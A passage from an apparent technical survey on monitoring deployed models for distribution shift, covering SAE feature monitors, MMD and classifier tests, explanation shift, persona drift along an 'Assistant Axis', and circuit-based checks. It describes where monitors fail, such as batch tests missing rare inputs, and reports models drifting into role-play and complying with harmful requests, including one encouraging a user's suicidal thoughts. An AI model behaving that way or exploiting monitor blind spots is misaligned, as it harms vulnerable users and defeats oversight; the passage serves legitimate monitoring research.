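The opposite problem appeared with names that were missing from the SAE's training sentences. None of the ten features was the most active for any of the eight new names. Instead, the most active feature was always one of three others, and it was the same one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. GPT-2 still answered all these sentences correctly, so a monitor that flagged unfamiliar features would have raised a false alarm every time. The evidence comes from one sentence pattern, a small model and a small SAE, but it shows that such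 a monitor can miss a change in the features' influence and can also flag a harmless change in which features are active.

### Why another SAE learns other features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn different features, because many sets of features give nearly the same loss. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for dogs, while another has separate features for large and small dogs. A monitor that tracks a named feature therefore depends on which SAE it uses.

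Suresh and colleagues argue that the energy score still works despite this because it does not depend on what any single feature means. They cite evidence that the full feature sets of different SAEs span the same space. This does not quite establish their claim, since thousands of directions can span an entire layer of 512 numbers, and the number of features an activation needs depends on where the individual directions point. More convincingly, they repeated the work on the small GPT-2 with SAEs trained from three other sets of random weights and got nearly identical energy distributions and fine-tuning results.

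However, all of these SAEs were trained on the same stories. If those stories never produce some kind of activation, the SAEs may all represent it poorly, so we can't tell from their agreement whether a high energy comes from the model or from the dictionary.

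## Drift across many inputs: comparing batches of representations and attributions

A score for single inputs can miss a change that is small for each input but shared by all of them. Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference set, and the mean moves to 0.1 after deployment. Ranking inputs by this activation separates new inputs from reference inputs with an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. But the average over 10,000 inputs normally varies by only about 0.01, so a shift of 0.1 is ten times the usual variation. Representation drift is a change over time in the distribution of a model's activations, and a monitor detects it by comparing batches.

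### Two ways to compare batches

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare two batches of activations in the same way as two batches of inputs. It adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. A common measure of similarity is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set σ to the median distance between points.

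For example, let one neuron have activations 0 and 1 on two reference inputs and 2 and 3 on two new inputs, with σ = 1. The similarity within each pair is e⁻¹, or 0.368. The four similarities between reference and new inputs average 0.101. MMD² is therefore 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.534.

To judge whether that value is large, the engineer pools the activations, splits them into two groups at random many times and recomputes MMD² for each split. The result is significant if few random splits give a value as high as the real one. Four activations can form two pairs in only three ways. The real split gives the highest value of the three, but that would happen by chance a third of the time. With ten old and ten new activations, there are 92,378 possible splits, so a clear separation would be strong evidence of a shift.

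The alternative is a classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) examined in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The engineer trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using half of each group, and tests it on the rest. With 200 test cases, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so 60% is good evidence of a shift. With 20 test cases, the standard deviation is 11 points, so 60% is little evidence. The classifier can learn which directions differ, whereas MMD with this kernel gives every direction the same weight. But *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the classifier test is unsuitable for small datasets because part of the sample goes to training.

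Rabanser and colleagues measured how much larger batches help tests detect shift. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets in ways such as adding noise, rotating images and removing some of one class, then counted how often each test detected the change at a 5% significance level. One test compared an image classifier's class probabilities, which are a simple record of how the model handled the images.

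| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The model's class probabilities, one at a time | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Whole images, with a classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The class probabilities did best at every batch size shown here. Even with them, the test detected small amounts of noise in only 10% of cases with 10,000 images. The researchers ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because it compares every pair, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the batch size.

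### What a batch hides

A batch test can easily miss a few dangerous inputs. If a share ε of the new inputs comes from a foreign source and the rest from the reference distribution, MMD² is ε² times what it would be for the foreign inputs alone. If one input in a thousand is foreign, MMD² is a millionth of that value. A detector that scores each input separately could still flag the foreign one.

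Rabanser and colleagues found the same weakness in the test on class probabilities. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images. With 100 images, the figures were 64% and 25%. They suggest that outlier detection may work better when a shift affects few images, and note that a batch test cannot determine whether a particular image is out of distribution.

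Large batches also reveal differences that hardly matter. When the researchers compared MNIST's standard training and test sets, which many people treat as samples from the same distribution, they found a shift. The sixes lean slightly further right in the training set. A test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

### Explanation shift

Comparing attributions might remove some irrelevant differences, because it ignores changes in features the model does not use. Mougan and colleagues give separate definitions for inputs, predictions and attributions, all of which apply to whole datasets:

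- New data are out of distribution if the inputs x come from a different distribution than the training inputs.
- New data have out-of-distribution predictions if the distribution of f(x) differs from that in training.
- New data have out-of-distribution explanations if the distribution of S(f, x) differs, where S(f, x) is the list of attributions for the input's features.

Explanation shift is a difference in attributions between batches, mostly measured with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the feature's value becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. The Shapley values for one input add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction.

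For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature j is a_j(x_j − μ_j), where a_j is its weight and μ_j its mean. Each attribution is the input, centred and rescaled by how much the model relies on it, so a feature with zero weight has zero attribution.

The detector is a classifier test on attributions. The engineer trains the model f, then computes its attributions for held-out data from the training distribution and for the new data. The engineer then trains a second model, often a logistic regression, to tell the two sets apart. An AUROC near 0.5 on examples left out of the second model's training indicates no detectable explanation shift. If the AUROC is higher, the second model's coefficients show which features' attributions changed.

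Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* that an ordinary shift alarm indicates a change but not its cause. Knowing which features to examine narrows the search for the cause, though it does not identify it.

### When inputs, predictions and attributions disagree

Mougan and colleagues built an example in which only the inputs shift. They trained a model on three variables to predict a target that depended on the product of the first two. Adding 1 to the third variable in the new data changed the input distribution, but tests found no change in the predictions or attributions. An input monitor would have flagged the shift even though the third variable had no effect on the target.

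The attributions for an input add up to its prediction minus a constant, so the distribution of predictions cannot change unless the distribution of attributions does. But attributions can shift without changing the distribution of predictions, as in the earlier example of a model that adds two numbers whose ranges swap.

To compare sensitivity, the researchers trained a set of decision trees on x₁x₂ + x₃ with independent inputs, then gradually raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂ in the new data. They trained another set on real census records of white people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, leaving race out of the features, then gradually raised the share of Black people in the new data. The table shows how closely each score followed the size of the shift, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

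| Score | Constructed data | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier test on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Classifier test on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Classifier test on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The constructed case suits attributions particularly well. When two independent variables have mean zero, the attribution to each is half their product. If the variables then become correlated, the average attribution rises from zero to half the correlation, which a logistic regression can easily detect. A logistic regression on the variables themselves cannot detect the change, because their averages stay the same.

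On the income data, a plain test of the inputs did about as well as the attributions, and Mougan and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant. When the income model was a logistic regression, attributions scored 0.98 and the classifier test on predictions scored 0.67. These figures all measure whether a score grows with the share of unfamiliar people, not whether the model makes more mistakes about them.

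The size of the measured shift also depends on the models involved. In another version of the experiment, the researchers paired seven types of predictive model with six types of detector, and the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. These values are high enough to reveal a shift in a large batch but of little use for picking out individuals. Decision trees one or two levels deep showed almost no explanation shift, while deeper trees showed more. An engineer therefore cannot reuse one model's threshold for another.

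In another set of experiments, researchers found differences that a test of the inputs alone would miss. They trained models on California data from 2014 and applied them to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. Puerto Rico had the largest explanation shift in three of the four prediction tasks, and Kansas had the largest in the fourth. For the model that predicted whether someone had a job, the detector identified citizenship and military service as the main differences in Puerto Rico. Difficulties with hearing or sight contributed almost nothing.

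### What attributions add to activations

Attributions leave out information that a layer stores but the model never uses, such as the background in the earlier example of shapes. They also link an alarm to features that staff can check. Naveed and colleagues list changes in feature attribution among the properties that production systems already monitor.

How an engineer compares attributions also affects which shifts they detect. One method ranks features by their average importance and checks whether the order has changed. Mougan and colleagues show that this method misses shifts that change the attributions but preserve the order. In the income experiment, the correlation between the method's output and the size of the shift was 0.81 for decision trees and 0.37 for logistic regression.

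Input attributions do not show how the model used each feature, so two different computations could have the same attributions. They also cannot reveal concept shift on their own. When labels are available for the new data, Mougan and colleagues suggest training a second model on it and comparing its attributions with those of the old model. In a test where the target changed from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂², the inputs, labels and predictions kept the same distributions, but the two models' attributions differed.

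### Persona drift in conversations

Mougan and colleagues tested only tabular data and left open whether explanation shift is useful for text or images. For a language model, an operator can instead track activations along a direction with a known meaning. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to measure whether a chatbot was still behaving like the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be.

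They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions while playing 275 characters, among them an analyst, a ghost and a trickster, and answered the same questions as itself. The researchers averaged the activations over the words of each response. They then subtracted the average for fully played characters from the average for the default assistant:

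v = mean assistant activation − mean role-playing activation

This difference is the Assistant Axis. An activation's position along it is the projection ⟨h, v⟩, and a lower value means the model is further from its usual persona.

To see how this position changes during a conversation, the researchers had other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about AI and self-awareness.

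Much of the movement followed the user's latest message, although "drift" suggests that each response moves a little further from the last. A numerical summary of that message, made by a separate model, explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous response. A monitor could therefore predict much of this shift from the user's messages alone, without the chatbot's activations.

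Lu and colleagues also tested whether a low position comes before harmful answers. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining character prompts with harmless questions, and recorded the model's position during its first response. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The further the first response lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

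The position therefore gives some advance warning, but it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the model complied. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The researchers do not report a detection rate or false alarm rate for any threshold, so these results do not show how well the axis would work as an alarm.

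In one conversation they present, Llama gradually moved away from the assistant end as a simulated user became more distressed, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Its position shifted as its answers got worse, so this case does not show how much earlier a monitor could have intervened. In another conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a trader in inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations later brought the model back towards the assistant end, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

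To test whether the position affects behaviour, the researchers prevented it from falling below a limit τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The formula changes the projection only when it is below τ, and raises it to τ if v has length 1. Applying this to several adjacent layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that exploit role-play, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. This is causal evidence that the direction influences harmful behaviour, but it does not show that every departure along it is harmful, and many role-playing requests are legitimate.

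### Drift between conversations

An operator could also average the projection over all of a day's conversations and watch for changes, but the average depends on what people ask about. Suppose coding conversations have an average projection of 30 and emotional ones an average of 10. If the share of emotional conversations rises from 10% to 30%, the daily average falls from 28 to 24, even though the model handles each kind as before. Comparing conversations on the same subject would avoid this false alarm. Updating the model can also move the activations, so the operator would then need a new baseline.

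Tracking only the Assistant Axis misses any change at right angles to it, whereas MMD compares whole activations and may dilute a change in one direction among thousands of others. In a sample of real chats, the full set of role directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues add that their simulated users may not behave like real ones, and that they did not test the largest commercial models or any model in a reasoning mode.

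### Testing for harm

MMD, classifier tests and explanation shift can all respond to harmless changes, as MMD did at the second new hospital in the pathology study. Rabanser and colleagues tried to identify the harmful changes using a few labels. They took the inputs that the classifier separating old inputs from new was most confident were new, labelled them, and checked the model's accuracy on them. In one case, the batch test detected that objects were photographed from different angles than in training, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The method needed labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because it selects the most unusual inputs, the measured accuracy may be lower than the accuracy on the whole batch.

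A more direct approach is to test for a rise in the model's expected loss, which for a classifier can be its error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore benign shifts and allow continuous checking without more false alarms. Repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is over 99%.

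Their method uses confidence bounds that hold at all times together. As *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* sets it out, the alarm sounds when

L_t > U₀ + ε

where L_t is a lower bound on the average loss since deployment, U₀ is an upper bound on the loss under normal conditions, and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The operator chooses the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

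This requires labels, but the method in the newer paper needs fewer of them. A second model supplies approximate labels for a large batch, and a small set of true labels is used to correct their bias. Suppose the approximate labels give an error rate of 12% on the large batch and 10% on the small set, where the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. The false alarm guarantee holds even if the second model labels badly, although the alarm may then come later. For a chatbot, the second model can be another language model that judges the answers.

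Averaging the loss since deployment can delay the alarm. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 100 days and then 15%, its running average takes another 100 days to reach 10%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, this definition doesn't count the shift as harmful until then. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead looks for the point where the loss changed, and shows that the expected delay is shorter for larger rises in loss.

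Without labels, a test for harm has to rest on assumptions. Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), states that a loss of performance can't be measured without such assumptions, even with attributions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models in place of labels. If models that fit the training data equally well give different answers to a new input, at least one of them is wrong. The method's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and models that share a shortcut may agree on the same wrong answer.

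## Changed circuits: whether the model computes its answer in the same way

Comparing circuits is the most direct way to check whether a model processes an input in a familiar way. A circuit describes which components passed information to which others, which activations, SAE features and input attributions do not. Here, the processing summary φ_f is a list of the model's internal connections, with a score for how much each one affects the output.

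Most researchers estimate these scores by averaging over many inputs, so they are comparing datasets. To check a single answer, an experimenter instead copies part of one run of the model into another.

### Circuit Shift Score

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Circuit Shift Score for detecting, without labels, a fall in a deployed vision transformer's accuracy. The score is the distance between the model's circuit on reference images and its circuit on new ones.

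An edge carries one component's output into another component. To score an edge directly, an experimenter replaces what it carries with the average over the dataset and measures how much the model's output changes. This takes a separate run for every edge. A faster estimate, called edge attribution patching, uses a gradient:

edge score ≈ (average activation − actual activation) × gradient

The gradient here is taken with respect to the input to the receiving component.

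*Inside-Out* defines several distances between two circuits. One of them puts the scores of all edges in a list e and compares the directions of the two lists:

distance = 1 − (e_ref · e_new) / (‖e_ref‖ ‖e_new‖)

Suppose a model has three edges, with scores of (4, 3, 0) on reference images and (4, 0, 3) on new ones. The first edge matters as much as before, but the model now relies on the third instead of the second. The cosine distance between the two sets of scores is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36.

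Another version keeps only the highest-scoring edges of each circuit. The distance is then the fraction of distinct edges that appear in only one of the two circuits. In the example, keeping two edges from each circuit gives three distinct edges, two of which appear in only one circuit, so the distance is about 0.67.

Peng and colleagues tested one model for each of four image collections, using 80 shifted datasets in total. These included photographs and paintings for a model trained on sketches, tissue slides from new patients and hospitals, satellite images from different regions and years, and blurred or snowy versions of ImageNet photographs. They report that the score's correlation with performance was on average 34.1% better than that of existing label-free measures, such as the model's confidence.

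Even when the correlation is high, the operator still has to choose a threshold. The researchers chose theirs using images artificially altered with effects such as fog, noise and cartoon outlines. A threshold chosen this way may not suit a real shift that changes the circuit differently.

An apparent change of circuit may also come from errors in the edge scores. *Inside-Out* compares six ways of scoring edges. For each, it keeps the top-scoring edges, replaces what all the others carry with averages, and measures how far the output departs from the full model's. On ImageNet, the deviation was 0.73 for a random ranking of edges, 0.38 for edge attribution patching and 0.10 for the best method. On a small network that classified coloured digits, two of the six methods did worse than the random ranking.

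### Decision Pattern Shift

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, use a simpler summary, which covers one layer of a convolutional image classifier. Such a layer has many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern anywhere in the image. The contribution of channel k to class c is

p_k = w_k × a_k

where a_k is the channel's average activation over the image and w_k is the average gradient of the logit for class c with respect to that channel. If two channels have activations of 2 and 3 and gradients of 1 and 0, their contributions are 2 and 0. The second channel is more active but has no effect on this class, so the summary leaves it out.

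The Decision Pattern Shift of an image is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its channel contributions and the average for its class in training. It measures how differently the evidence is divided among channels.

These contributions separated images by class better than activations did. For a ResNet on ImageNet, pairs of images from the same class had an average similarity of 0.96 in contributions and 0.88 in activations. The similarity between a class's average pattern and that of the most similar other class was 0.31 in contributions and 0.55 in activations.

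Deng and colleagues then compared the shift of each test image with its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeded the average training loss for its class. The correlation was at least 0.78 on every dataset and architecture they tested. However, they calculated the shift using the image's true class. The contributions to that class add up approximately to its logit, and the loss falls as this logit rises, so some of the correlation follows from the definitions.

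In use, the true class is unknown, so an operator would have to substitute the model's prediction. That could hide errors, as one of the paper's experiments suggests. The researchers trained a network on digits whose colours almost determined their class, then tested it on randomly coloured ones. The shifts fell into several clusters, because different colours produced different patterns. If the network labels a 3 as a 7 because the 3 has the usual colour of a 7, the contributions to the class "7" may look entirely normal, and only a comparison with the pattern for "3" would reveal the problem.

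The measure responded more to some shifts than to others. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 25% with added snow, about 50% with blurring and about 70% with reduced contrast, and the pattern shifts grew in the same order. On STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs, accuracy fell by less than 20% and the pattern shifts stayed close to those for ordinary test images.

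### Circuit Alignment Score

Before deployment, a developer may want to know which of several models will perform best on kinds of data that nobody has collected yet. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* proposes ranking them by how consistent their circuits are across the kinds of data already available. One of its benchmarks, PACS, contains pictures of seven classes in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained models on three styles and tested them on the fourth.

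They found a separate circuit for every class in every style. They switched off one unit at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and kept the units with the largest effects. To find the edges, they switched off each of these units again and measured the effect on the kept units in the next layer.

A graph kernel then compares two circuits by counting the small branching patterns they have in common. The result is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. For c classes, this gives a matrix S, in which S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

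CAS = mean of the diagonal entries S_ii − mean of the other entries S_ij

It is high if each class keeps its circuit when the style changes and different classes have different circuits. The following invented matrix compares photographs with paintings for two classes:

| | Dog, paintings | Guitar, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Guitar, photographs | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The diagonal entries average 0.7 and the others 0.25, so the CAS is 0.45. If the circuit for dogs changes with the style and the first entry falls to 0.4, the CAS drops to 0.25. It also drops to 0.25 if the dog circuit stays the same but the guitar circuit for paintings comes to resemble it, raising the 0.3 entry to 0.7. Because both problems give the same CAS, telling them apart requires looking at the matrix.

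The researchers computed the score for 48 models, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. They compared it with CKA (centred kernel alignment), which measures whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in two sets of activations. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with accuracy on the domain left out of training, such as the fourth style in PACS. The other two benchmarks have 65 and 345 classes.

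| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-back images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Plain accuracy on familiar images beat CKA everywhere, so it is the harder baseline for CAS. CAS also matched the intuition that photographs are closer to paintings than to sketches. Averaged over the models, it was 0.62 between photographs and paintings and 0.28 between photographs and sketches. CKA was higher for photographs and sketches (0.77) than for photographs and paintings (0.65).

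The paper explains this with a proof that activation measures cannot detect when a network computes the same result in a different way. In the proof, "activations" means only the features computed just before the output. A different computation would normally change the activations in the layers where it takes place, so the proof does not rule out detecting it there.

A second proof concerns the ranking itself. The score of a model is an average over M sampled domains, and the chance of putting two models in the wrong order is at most

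σ² / (M × m²)

where m is the true gap between their scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from one domain to another. If m equals σ and there are three domains, the bound is 1/3. With more domains, the estimated ranking approaches the true ranking by CAS.

To rank models by accuracy, the paper then assumes that a model with higher accuracy on new domains always has a higher true CAS. This assumption is most of what a user would want proved, but the paper proves only a limiting case, in which models with perfect accuracy keep their circuits. Across the benchmarks, measured rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.93 support the assumption as an approximation, and most ranking mistakes are between models of similar accuracy.

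CAS needs labelled images from at least two domains, but none from the new domain. The paper nevertheless describes it as a prediction from the weights alone. The researchers insert small trainable modules into each frozen network. The circuits consist of units in these modules, plus attention heads in vision transformers, so the score partly measures the added modules.

### Several circuits for one task

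Comparing a new circuit with an average reference circuit assumes that the model has one usual way of doing the task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, does not have one usual way of doing addition.

Sun sorted problems by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight, which gives 64 kinds of problem. For each kind, Sun scored each of more than 79,000 edges by how much removing it worsened the model's answers, and computed the rank correlation between every pair of score lists. A model has high circuit stability if these correlations are high on average.

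Linking kinds of problem with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families. Problems with the longer number first formed one family, and those with the longer number second formed another. The order doesn't affect the sum, but for some pairs of lengths, the model's accuracy differed by more than 20% between the two orders. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 merged all the kinds into one family, so the circuits also had much in common.

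A monitor that compared every problem with one average circuit could flag problems from less common families, even if the reference set included those families. Keeping a reference circuit for each family would avoid this, but the operator would need to know which kinds of problem to separate.

### Checking one answer with an interchange intervention

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) test individual answers. They identify an intermediate quantity, or causal variable, that the model computes when it gets a task right. For a new prompt, they then check whether the model has computed that variable and whether its answer depends on it.

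Their indirect object task uses the same kind of sentence as Munigety's study. In "Anna and Ben were at the office. Ben gave a key to", the answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once. The causal variable is the position of that name, which is "first" here. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers located the variable in layers 9 to 12, at the last token of the repeated name's second appearance.

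Finding it takes pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. An interchange intervention runs the model on one prompt while replacing the variable with its value from the other. This is activation patching restricted to a few directions. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that hold the variable, the mixed activation is

h_mixed = h_base − QᵀQ h_base + QᵀQ h_source

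Suppose an activation has two numbers and the variable is stored in the first. If h_base is (−1, 5) and h_source is (1, 2), then h_mixed is (1, 5), with the variable from the source prompt and everything else from the base prompt. Training adjusts Q so that the mixed runs give the answers the hypothesis predicts as often as possible. For the indirect object task, the researchers used 256 directions.

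They call their main test counterfactual simulation. The source is the new prompt about Anna and Ben. The base is a prompt the model is known to answer correctly, such as "Carol and David were at the park. Carol threw a ball to", where the answer is "David" and the position is "second". Copying in "first" from the source should change the answer to "Carol". If the model still outputs "David", it did not set the position variable properly on the new prompt.

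The experimenter repeats this with other base prompts and averages the results. If nine of ten mixed runs give the expected name, the score is 0.9. Using many base prompts reduces the influence of incidental details, such as the names or the place.

The expected value can come from the new prompt or from the model's answer to it. In the indirect object task, the prompt alone determines this value, but a short program could then find the right name without the model.

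Naming the country of a city is a more realistic case, because a monitor may not know the answer. Suppose the model says that Kyoto is in Japan. The experimenter copies the "country" variable from that run into prompts about other cities. If the model then answers "Japan" for those cities, its original answer agrees with the variable. This test can expose a weak or missing variable, but if the model has stored the wrong country and gives it as the answer, the variable and the answer will still agree.

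### Ten changes to the prompts

Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task. They change details that should not affect how a model solves it, and they chose changes that lowered accuracy. They tested two such changes on each of five tasks:

| Task | Usual accuracy | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 98% | Chinese names: 83% | reworded as a story with a question: 71% |
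| Is a price between two limits? | 96% | another currency symbol: 91% | typos: 80% |
| Country of a city | 90% | field names in another language: 86% | worked examples from a single country: 78% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65% | options labelled Alfa to Delta: 60% | a false fifth option: 55% |
| Following an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages | 97% | longer passages: 96% | reworded question: 92% |

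For each setting, they drew equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured how well different scores separated them. Alternatives included the model's confidence in its answer and a correctness probe, trained on the activations at the prompt's last token to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs for one change to each task and, for confidence, includes only the best of four versions of the score.

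| Change | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Another currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Field names in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| A false fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Testing only on familiar data can mislead. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.955, higher than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed.

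The researchers also varied the severity of one shift. They showed the model two cities in the same country, each paired with that country's name, and then asked about a city in a different country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the AUROC of the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

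The results were weaker on MMLU, where confidence reached 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785 on ordinary questions. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism the researchers could assume for all of them was choosing among lettered options. The variable they checked, the position of the chosen option, can help show whether the model turned its choice into the right letter, but not whether it reasoned correctly about the algebra or the law.

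### Where to look and what to read there

Some of the gain comes from using the activations that hold the causal variable. When the researchers trained the same kind of correctness probe on these activations, its AUROC with Chinese names rose from 0.607 to 0.806. With another currency symbol it rose only from 0.627 to 0.693, well below counterfactual simulation.

Another method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the activations and uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score. A low probability means the activation falls between the usual values or outside their range. Value probing needs no examples of wrong answers and no mixed runs, but it usually did worse. With Chinese names, it reached 0.611.

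An accurate intervention does not guarantee an accurate monitor. Directions that gave the predicted answer more often in mixed runs usually also predicted correctness better. Once the interventions almost always succeeded, however, improving them further did not improve the prediction of correctness. Some activations in early layers strongly controlled the answer but did little to predict whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early quantities easily whether or not it makes a mistake later. A monitor that checks only one variable cannot detect an error that arises after that variable is computed.

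### Predicting accuracy, rankings or single errors

The methods in this section answer different needs, so their correlations and AUROCs are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it predicts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Shift Score | how one model's accuracy varies between datasets | a batch of new inputs, without labels |
| Decision Pattern Shift | excess loss on an image, class or dataset | the true classes |
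| Circuit Alignment Score | which of several models will do best on new domains | labelled data from at least two domains |
| Circuit stability | where a model's performance on a task is uneven | problems sorted into kinds |
| Counterfactual simulation | whether one answer is correct | correctly answered examples and a known causal variable |

An operator who wants to stop individual wrong answers can use only counterfactual simulation or the probes that need less compute. Decision Pattern Shift gives a value for a single image, but computing it as defined requires the correct class. Circuit Shift Score describes a whole batch, so, like other batch tests, it can miss a few bad inputs.

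Checking a variable's value can also reveal errors that comparing connections would miss. The bracket counter fails on long lists even though it uses its usual circuit. A monitor could copy the model's "open bracket" signal from a long list into a short one and check whether the model closes as many brackets as the long list requires. This would catch the error, but only because someone had worked out the correct number, so the monitor would be testing whether the computation is right as well as whether it is familiar.

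Few tasks have a known causal variable. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that methods based on features and circuits often struggle to anticipate failures in real use, and proposes looking for system-level measurements that predict them, much as doctors use biomarkers. The strong results from Huang and colleagues are compatible with this because they come mostly from short tasks with simple rules. Counterfactual simulation also requires an extra run of the model for every base prompt, which would take a lot of compute for long answers.

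Smaller circuits might make such checks more practical. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removes the weakest edges from a language model and trains a small add-on so that the remaining edges reproduce the original outputs. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the strongest method that doesn't change the weights. With equal numbers of edges, they also predicted the original model's errors better in 10 of 11 settings.

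The add-on can reroute the computation, so the smaller circuit may differ from the one the original model uses. On the indirect object task, Senthil Kumar compared the condensed circuit with an earlier, detailed study of the heads involved. The circuit had 24 attention heads, 17 of which had roles documented in that study. A circuit of matching accuracy from the unchanged model had 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role.

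## When two computations count as the same mechanism

A monitor for unfamiliar computation needs a rule for when two computations are the same. Under a structural rule, two inputs share a mechanism if the same components and connections produce both outputs. A causal rule counts two computations as the same if they play the same role, meaning that an experimenter can copy an intermediate result from one run into the other and the model continues as if it had computed that result itself. Under a parameter rule, two inputs share a mechanism if both outputs depend on the same weights. An experimenter can estimate this by making many small changes to the weights and checking whether the losses on the two inputs rise and fall together.

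These rules can give different counts even for a network that only doubles numbers. Suppose each input is a number x with a colour. Unit A outputs w_A × x for red inputs and 0 for blue ones. Unit B outputs w_B × x for blue inputs and 0 for red ones. The answer is the sum of the two outputs, and both weights are 2. The structural rule gives two mechanisms, because red inputs use A and blue inputs use B. The causal rule gives one, because copying A's output for a red 3, which is 6, into B during a run on a blue 5 changes the answer from 10 to 6, the correct answer for a 3. The parameter rule gives two, because changing w_A affects only red inputs. If both units shared one weight, as units in convolutional networks do across positions in an image, the parameter rule would give one mechanism and the structural rule would still give two.

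The choice of rule determines what a monitor can infer from the model's past record. Correct answers on red inputs, however many there are, test w_A but not w_B. Swaps can also miss a fault. If w_B were 3 by mistake, copying 6 from A into B would still give 6. Only the reverse swap would expose the error, because it puts 15 where the correct result is 10.

### Common and rare words

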